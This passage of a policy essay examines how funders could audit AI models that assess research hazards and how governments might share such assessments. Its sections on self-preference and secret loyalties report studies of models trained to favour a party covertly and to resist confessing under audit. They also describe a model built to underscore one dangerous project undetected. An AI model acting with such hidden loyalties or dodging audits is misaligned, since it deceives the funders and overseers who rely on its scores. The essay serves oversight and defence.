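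One remedy is to remove names and institutions before scoring. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, reviewers scored 1,200 real NIH applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists, in both original and redacted form. Redaction cut the racial gap in scores by about half because it lowered white scientists' scores, while Black scientists' scores didn't improve.

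Some reviewers still worked out whose application they were reading. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* attributes this to scientists working in tiny niches and often citing themselves. A model that has read most of the literature may well be better than a person at identifying applicants.

Redaction also hides facts that affect how dangerous an experiment is, such as the laboratory's containment facilities. Anthropic's worry about the chikungunya proposal depended partly on the military institute where the work would happen. The funder could first have the model score the experiment without names. A human reviewer would then add the facts about the laboratory and record how much those facts changed the assessment, so that an auditor could check whether reviewers always treated famous institutions more leniently.

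### Planted proposals

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its staff with fake evidence disguised as real casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center studied the way evidence normally arrives in each of six sections so that the fakes would look ordinary. The disguise matters because examiners may behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may therefore overstate their accuracy.

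A funder could plant proposals with known answers in the same way. This would test the whole system, including whether staff submit everything and pass on the results. Even if the assessor caught every planted danger, the funder would need to plant 59 dangerous proposals to be 95% confident that the assessor misses fewer than one in twenty.

The planted test proposals also have to be new to the provider. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider who sees the test data in advance can build a model that is over 99% accurate on the test but under 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. The funder should therefore fix the model version before writing the test proposals, and retire any that the provider may have seen.

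Good planted applications take a lot of work, since an expert has to write them convincingly and reviewers may spend hours on each one. A realistic dangerous proposal is also an information hazard. Disguised versions of already public experiments would be safer, but a model might recognize them.

### A fingerprint of the rules

A cryptographic commitment lets a funder prove later that it didn't change its criteria, without revealing them at the start. It uses the same kind of hash that Anthropic published for unfixed software flaws:

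1. Before the call for proposals opens, the funder puts the instructions, the threshold and the exact model version into one file, along with a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it with the call.
3. After the decisions, it gives the file to an auditor, who checks that it still matches the published hash.

The commitment is binding because the funder can't feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. A dishonest funder could still prepare several files, publish all their hashes and later reveal whichever file suits it best, so each call should have only one published hash. Computing a hash takes almost no computing time.

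The hash doesn't show that the funder used the file. An auditor can check this by rerunning some proposals. If the funder gave 20 of 1,000 proposals special treatment, a random sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for only one proposal, the chance is 10%. The auditor also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

The assessor is harder to audit when an outside supplier runs it. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise. This is difficult to detect from outside when the fraction is small, partly because honest providers also use different settings without documenting them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the model on secure hardware that publishes hashes of the model and the test code, so that users could check they were dealing with the audited model.

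Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines such proofs with cryptographic commitments to show the public that every decision followed the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to secret rules and adds protection against backdating the records. Producing these proofs for a large language model takes a lot of computing, so rerunning a sample of assessments is probably more practical for now.

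### A model that favors its maker

Some favoritism seems to arise without anyone planning it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models associated their own names and makers with positive words. The preference also affected decisions. For example, GPT-4o was told which model it was, and it rated a hospital chatbot as safer when the chatbot supposedly ran on that model. A one-line instruction giving GPT-4o a different identity reversed the preference.

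Telling the models to be neutral barely helped. In the decision tests, the share of responses favoring the model's own side fell from 65.6% to 64.9%. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.04 on the yogurt funder's scale, so they would matter mainly near the threshold. These results also come from old models.

Deliberate favoritism could be much stronger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "secret loyalty" for a model that advances someone's interests without disclosing it. The paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The model is apparently xAI's Grok 4, which users could see searching for Elon Musk's opinions in 2025. If an assessor returned only a score, its users could not see a search like this.

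Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favor one politician in narrow circumstances. A set of standard tests that relied only on questioning the models found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician the models favored, even if they knew the circumstances. When they did know the politician, the best result for any test was 17%. Reading the training data worked better. In a mixture where one example in eight was tainted, another AI system rated seven samples at its highest level of concern, and five of them were tainted. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might hide the tainted examples better.

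In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of problems. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and taught them not to confess. An AI auditor identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%. These figures are somewhat generous because the auditor had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do better.

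One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, where several members of the team work. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, but only on models with the weaker training against confession.

A clean audit is weak evidence that an assessor has no covert bias. But auditors of a hazard assessor can guess who would benefit from such a bias. They can start with the maker, its investors and its largest customers, and compare the scores for those companies' projects with scores for similar projects elsewhere. They should also have access to the training data, although a company may object that this exposes its trade secrets. The simplest precaution is never to rely solely on a company's model to assess that company's projects or its competitors'.

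### Published statistics

Statistics by institution and field can reveal unfairness that no single file shows. Suppose an assessor flags 5% of proposals in a field, but eight of the 40 from one university. Chance alone would produce eight or more flags less than once in a thousand times. But an auditor who checks 200 universities of that size every year should still expect a false alarm about one year in seven, so a high count is a reason to read the files, not proof of unfairness.

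Small groups lose some privacy. If a teaching college submits one proposal and the table shows one flag, readers can tell which project was flagged. The funder can combine data from small institutions or across several years, but this makes bias against a small institution harder to see.

### A procedure for keeping things secret

Somebody still has to decide which assessments to withhold and for how long. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that a committee decide each case in which AI safety researchers want to hold back part of their work. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. For claims that could justify deploying an AI system, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments.

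The members complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
4. the level of disclosure, from fully public to delayed release
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction

If any part is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records what kind of material the committee withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and who signed it. Anyone can challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of that committee's members must be new to the case.

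A funder could adopt most of this for hazard assessments. The form would be useful even for the yogurt project, because a committee that tried to keep the assessment secret would struggle to describe a plausible attacker. But Navaie gives the lead researcher a seat. The nearest equivalent here would be the people who run the assessor, who might want to hide its mistakes, so they should give evidence without voting.

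The date also has less effect than it seems to. People can challenge a restriction that continues past it, but nothing becomes public automatically. A funder could instead release ordinary assessments by default on that date. Reasons that describe a truly dangerous project should stay secret until a new committee votes to release them, because an attacker could wait for a set date.

Each decision would take several experts' time, and publishing the signers' names could expose them to pressure. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure. Navaie tested a related scoring guide on eight AI papers, with a second person checking three of them, but this gives little evidence of how a committee would behave. Navaie also proposes random audits and a lottery to choose which claims are independently checked, but concedes that a well-funded organization could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

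### What gets past all of these

Checking whether the assessor followed its criteria can't reveal whether the criteria are bad. If the committee's criteria were as one-sided as the NSA's might have been in 1977, the hashes and reruns would only confirm that the model had applied them. Planted proposals wouldn't help if the same committee wrote the answers. Outside scientists could object only if they were allowed to read the criteria.

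An official can also bypass the approved assessor by pasting a proposal into any chatbot, getting a frightening paragraph and presenting it at a meeting as their own opinion. The official log would have no record of this. The funder could require every AI-based flag to cite a logged run, but it can't sensibly stop a person from raising a concern, and it may be unable to tell where the concern came from.

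The hardest abuse to catch may be a model built to give a low score to one dangerous project, which it identifies from the experiment itself. Removing the names doesn't help, the overall statistics hardly change, and a rerun gives the same low score. Other companies' models might score the project higher, unless they have the same flaw. Otherwise, a human expert has to read that particular proposal. If two experts each spent five hours on every proposal in a random 2% sample of 10,000 unflagged ones, the review would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, and there would still be a 98% chance that the sample didn't include the project.

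## Sharing assessments between countries

A funder has no say over a dangerous experiment in another country, however carefully it audits its own assessor. In 1977, a flu virus almost identical to strains that had last circulated in the 1950s spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union. Flu viruses in nature change constantly, so many scientists think this one came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. A government that knows about such a risk abroad has a selfish reason to warn the people running the experiment, since its own citizens could die.

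No governments appear to exchange AI assessments of research hazards, so the evidence on sharing them comes from economic theory, older arrangements for exchanging other sensitive information, and new international bodies that deal with AI.

### Why other governments may not believe a warning

Suppose a US agency's assessor gives a method for drying bacteria a high hazard score, and American diplomats pass the warning to China. The method may be dangerous, but Chinese officials also know that the United States would like Chinese biotechnology to fall behind.

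They have precedents for their doubts. In February 2003, when the United States was making its case for invading Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim was false and relied heavily on one Iraqi defector. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia sought to justify the war by accusing Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons program there. When Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China voted with it.

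Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a better-informed sender using cheap talk in effect divides the possible truths into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) contains a standard example that can be adapted to hazard scores. The true danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The receiving country wants to restrict the research by that amount. The sending country wants the restriction to be greater by a small amount b, because it gains when a rival slows down.

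Let b be 0.1. If the receiver believed exact scores, a sender who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6, so the receiver can't take the numbers literally. Only two messages can be credible, "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for dangers above it. The receiver responds with a restriction at the middle of the reported band, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a restriction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a sender who sees a lower danger gains nothing by saying "high".

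In this example, each band has to be wider than the one below it by 4b. The bands must also fit between 0 and 1, so N of them are possible only if

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

| Gap between the two countries' interests (b) | Levels of danger the sender can convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact score |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the warning tells the receiver nothing |

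At a gap of 0.1, a score of 0.81 conveys no more than a score of 0.31, and a simple flag would be just as informative. The top band is also the widest, so the recipient can't tell a possible catastrophe from a moderate concern.

Wolitzky adds that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message. Two countries with fairly close interests could get stuck in that equilibrium if each expects the other's warnings to be uninformative. In this example, both would be worse off, including the country that exaggerates.

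### What makes a warning more convincing

A country can back up its warning by stopping the same research at home. In the earlier example, a competitor's warning raised the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 14%. Suppose a rival country warns just as freely but also halts its own work in 80% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. A warning together with a halt then raises the estimate from 10% to 64%.

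The halt has to be visible, and the sender must have had something to give up. In 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. Ken Alibek helped run the Soviet program before he moved to the United States. He and his colleagues had no way to look inside American laboratories, and he later wrote that they hadn't believed Nixon.

The US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for some experiments, which makes American warnings about them more credible, although the ban doesn't cover privately funded work. But the policy also bars federal money for researchers in China and some other countries, which looks more like rivalry. Chinese readers could learn about the policy from Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translated *Science* report on why the new rules are controversial.

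Checkable evidence reduces the need for trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to communication in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. In February 1993, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) showed its board American satellite photographs of a suspected nuclear waste site in North Korea. The photographs came from an interested party, but the agency's own samples already contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium.

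A Chinese microbiologist can check an American hazard assessment by comparing its written reasons with the literature. If the American assessor flagged a set of public papers, Chinese officials could also run a Chinese model on the same papers within a day. Agreement wouldn't prove much, since models make many of the same mistakes, but a large disagreement would be worth investigating.

A third country can also compare warnings from rivals. In a simple case that Wolitzky describes, two senders tell the truth because the receiver responds to any disagreement between them with an action they both dislike. Governments seldom have such an action available. Still, if the United States and China both call an experiment dangerous, Brazil has better reason to believe it than if only one did.

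### What existing arrangements share

People run all of the arrangements below, and none of them was set up to exchange assessments of research projects.

| Arrangement | What it shares | Who receives it | Leaks and abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Refused exports and risk assessments | 42 countries and the EU | Members promise confidentiality |
| IAEA | Nuclear records and inspection results | Agency staff, with less going to its board | The agency can discipline staff, and a country can reject an inspector |
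| Nuclear test-ban organization | Data from about 300 monitoring stations | All countries that have signed the treaty | Little to leak, but a country can stop sending data |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yearly declarations from roughly half the members | Other members, sometimes the public | Members can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| WHO framework of 2022 | Advice on managing dual-use research | Everyone | Nothing secret to leak |

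#### Denial notices

The Australia Group began in 1985, after UN investigators found that Western countries had supplied some of the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq war. Its members coordinate controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. When one member refuses an export license, it notifies the others.

Suppose a dairy company in Senegal orders a large freeze-dryer to preserve yogurt bacteria. Some freeze-dryers are on the Australia Group's control list because a weapons program could use them too. Germany refuses the export license, so the dairy orders an equivalent machine from Japan. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), Japan can approve the sale only after consulting Germany, unless the refusal has expired or Germany has withdrawn it. Japan then makes its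 own decision.

A denial notice is credible because Germany gave up a sale to send it. The duty to consult also makes it harder for Japan to make the sale Germany refused. The system's best idea for hazard assessments may be that members learn about a refusal that has already cost the sender something.

Mistakes can spread through the same channel. The guidelines tell governments to consider whether anyone has previously refused the buyer, so a wrong refusal becomes evidence for refusing that buyer again. The guidelines give the dairy no right to read or contest the notice, although the German manufacturer may be able to appeal under German law.

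*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) also describes a regular meeting where the group's members share risk assessments and discuss specific countries. This is probably the closest thing to an existing exchange of hazard assessments, though it mostly covers weapons programs and suspicious purchases. Brockmann explains that concern has shifted from equipment toward know-how that spreads through scientific cooperation. The group finds it hard to agree on new technologies, partly because its members lack a shared assessment of the risks.

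#### The complaint from outside

To join the Australia Group, a country must make, export or transship controlled goods. Senegal would have trouble qualifying if it only imports them, and without membership it couldn't see the group's notices about its own companies. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Brockmann reports that the group has had to counter its image as a secret and exclusive cartel.

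China took this complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The 2021 text expresses concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urges governments not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents about 120 mostly developing countries, has made similar demands for decades. Both the movement and China also want a binding agreement on verifying the biological weapons ban.

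All 42 countries in the group voted against the resolutions or abstained. Brockmann thinks the resolutions drew support from old grievances about sanctions and licensing, but also reflect competition between China and the United States. China itself has since used export controls aggressively, for example on rare earths.

The guidelines say they aren't meant to impede peaceful trade, and Brockmann points to research suggesting that countries with good export controls become more trusted trading partners. But refusals are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many harmless purchases the group has stopped, and they can't confirm or dismiss the complaint. The group could help by publishing the number of refusals each year, by region and type of equipment, without naming any buyer.

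#### Confidential inspections and open data

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, the agency has to protect industrial secrets and generally can't pass what it learns to other governments, so a country can open a plant to inspectors without showing competitors how it works. The agency's board gets the information it needs to judge whether a country is complying. If the board finds that a country isn't, it reports this to all members and the UN Security Council.

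Journalists still routinely obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran, often on the day the board receives them. Iranian officials have accused the agency of exposing the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Nobody has proved this, but a government that believes it will tell inspectors less. A clearer abuse involved a separate UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs in the 1990s. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

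The organization that monitors nuclear tests is much more open. Its stations monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles, and every country that has signed the test-ban treaty can get the data. The organization analyzes the signals but leaves it to governments to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

This helped in February 2026, when an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The organization's head replied that its stations hadn't detected anything consistent with one, although they could miss a small enough explosion. Other governments therefore had some evidence of their own when weighing the American and Chinese accounts.

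The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so countries send their monitoring data voluntarily. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that could have detected radioactive particles stopped sending data. Open data sharing works only if the suspected country keeps sending data or there are enough stations in other places.

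Nobody can learn how to build a bomb from a recording of an earthquake or explosion, but the reasons given in a hazard assessment may help an attacker. The test-ban model therefore suits statistics and broad warnings, while the IAEA model suits detailed files.

### Biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no body to check that countries comply. Members spent years negotiating a verification agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would put defense and business secrets at risk. Both problems are real, because the same fermenter can make vaccines one week and a weapon the next, and an inspector who understands a company's process can take that knowledge elsewhere.

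Members are supposed to send in yearly declarations about high-security laboratories, defensive programs and unusual outbreaks. A small support office in Geneva circulates the declarations but can't investigate them. Russia's 2022 accusation went through the convention's complaint procedure and ended in the Security Council vote.

Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover AI-enabled threats and threats to agriculture as well as human disease. The same scope would suit an exchange of hazard assessments, because a crop disease can cross a border as easily as flu.

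WHO published its global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences in September 2022. It advises governments, funders, universities and publishers on how to find and manage risky research. The framework is voluntary and contains no request to report particular projects. WHO's binding health regulations require countries to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but that duty begins with an event such as an outbreak, not with a worrying research proposal.

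### The AI bodies of late 2026

Several international bodies now assess the dangers of AI models, for example whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. This differs from assessing whether a particular experiment is dangerous.

- The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, has a panel of experts summarize published research on general-purpose AI. Governments nominate some of them.
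- The network of national AI institutes began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and the EU, but not China. It compares methods for testing models.
- The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 although the United States voted against. It summarizes existing research, and its mandate excludes military uses.
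- More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped with Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It sets out what safety researchers should study, and describes itself as "not a policy document".

The Singapore document shows that experts from rival countries can agree on quite a lot. Its steering committee includes researchers from Tsinghua University and Berkeley, and people from Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. But they took part as individuals and agreed on open research questions. Casper and Mindermann expect risk research to be a shared interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property", and many hazard assessments would fall within those sensitive areas.

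The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which a group of governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026, comes closer. Its signers commit to information sharing and early warning, according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The details are weaker, since the signers only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", and see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

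The text doesn't mention assessments of research. A company could perhaps treat a case like Anthropic's five as a precursor signal, but it isn't required to, and there is no common format for reporting the case and no office to send it to.

The list of signers also limits the value of an alert. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies, and said that others could still join. The Dutch version a day later listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the US treasury secretary joined the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. If OpenAI found a dangerous project in a Chinese laboratory, an alert sent only to the signers wouldn't reach China, the one government that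 could inspect it. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

None of these bodies appears to exchange assessments of research hazards.

### Three ways to do it

#### One common assessor

An international body could run a single assessor for all countries. In a related proposal, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would help enforce the biological weapons ban with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". No such system appears to be operating.

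A neutral operator would avoid much of the cheap-talk problem, and every country would use the same scale. But governments would have to agree on its instructions, and whether harm has a "non-trivial likelihood" is a matter of opinion, unlike the weight of uranium that IAEA inspectors can measure. Countries would probably not submit their military research or most valuable commercial ideas. The operator's files would also be an obvious target for spies.

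In a safer version, countries would agree on an openly available model and one set of instructions, and each would run its own copy on its own computers. Published hashes would show that everyone had the same files, and no proposal would leave its country. However, attackers would also have the assessor, and a government could leave out its own most dangerous projects.

#### National assessors that exchange results

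Each country could keep its own assessor and send others the results, including the reasons when they are safe to share. Governments would give up much less control this way than if they shared one assessor. They would need to translate between risk categories, because China's biosecurity law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, while the US policy lists seven dangerous outcomes. They could calibrate their assessors by having each one score the same hundred invented proposals and comparing the results.

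Sharing assessments can increase the number of false alarms. Suppose ten countries assess the same published lines of research, and each wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent and every country acts on any flag, nearly 10% of the harmless research will be treated as hazardous. If at least two countries must flag the research before anyone acts, the figure falls to about 0.4%, though it would be higher if countries tend to make the same mistakes.

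#### Flags without reasons

Countries could also share only a project's name and the fact that it was flagged. This gives attackers the least technical help. In the cheap-talk example with a gap of 0.1, it also conveys as much as a score would. But it leaves out the reasons for the flag, which a suspicious government could check.

It is also the easiest design to abuse. Interpol, the international police organization, circulates notices asking countries to locate and arrest people, and some governments have used them against dissidents. In 2018, Thailand detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, and held him for more than two months after Bahrain obtained a notice that violated Interpol's own rules. People can ask an Interpol commission to correct or delete their files. A microbiologist who was flagged and refused visas in several countries would need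 a similar process, and would first have to find out that the flag existed.

#### Which to choose

The second design seems best for whole fields of research. A warning about a field doesn't name anyone, and scientists everywhere can check the reasons for it, as they did with mirror bacteria. Governments that issue these warnings should have to say whether they fund the same work themselves and what they have done about it, which would discourage empty warnings.

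A government worried about a single project should normally warn only the country where the laboratory is, and let experts from both sides discuss the reasons for the warning in person. Other countries don't need the researcher's name unless there is an immediate danger. If the host government is running the dangerous project itself, a private warning may only help it hide the evidence. The government that gave the warning would then have to decide whether to go to the Security Council with reasons that could also help an attacker.

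### What the country that warns gets in return

Most of these designs assume that a country will admit to dangers in its own laboratories, but recent experience gives countries reasons not to. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus and told the world. Within days, many governments banned flights from the region, although the variant was already in other countries. South Africa's foreign ministry said of the bans, "Excellent science should be applauded and not punished."

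Poorer countries also want benefits in return for what they share. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left out the details of how countries would share pathogens and receive vaccines and other benefits in exchange. They were still negotiating those details 16 months later, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). An exchange of hazard assessments could stall over the same issue if rich countries collected the warnings and kept the resulting vaccines and detection tools.

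An agreement could deal with both problems in advance. Members could promise not to ban travel, cancel grants or block equipment solely because a country had reported a risk in its own laboratory. They could also pay for the safety work that the assessment recommends. If Senegal reported that its dairy laboratory needed better containment, the sensible response would be to help pay for it. Refusing Senegal a freeze-dryer because of the report would discourage other countries from reporting risks.
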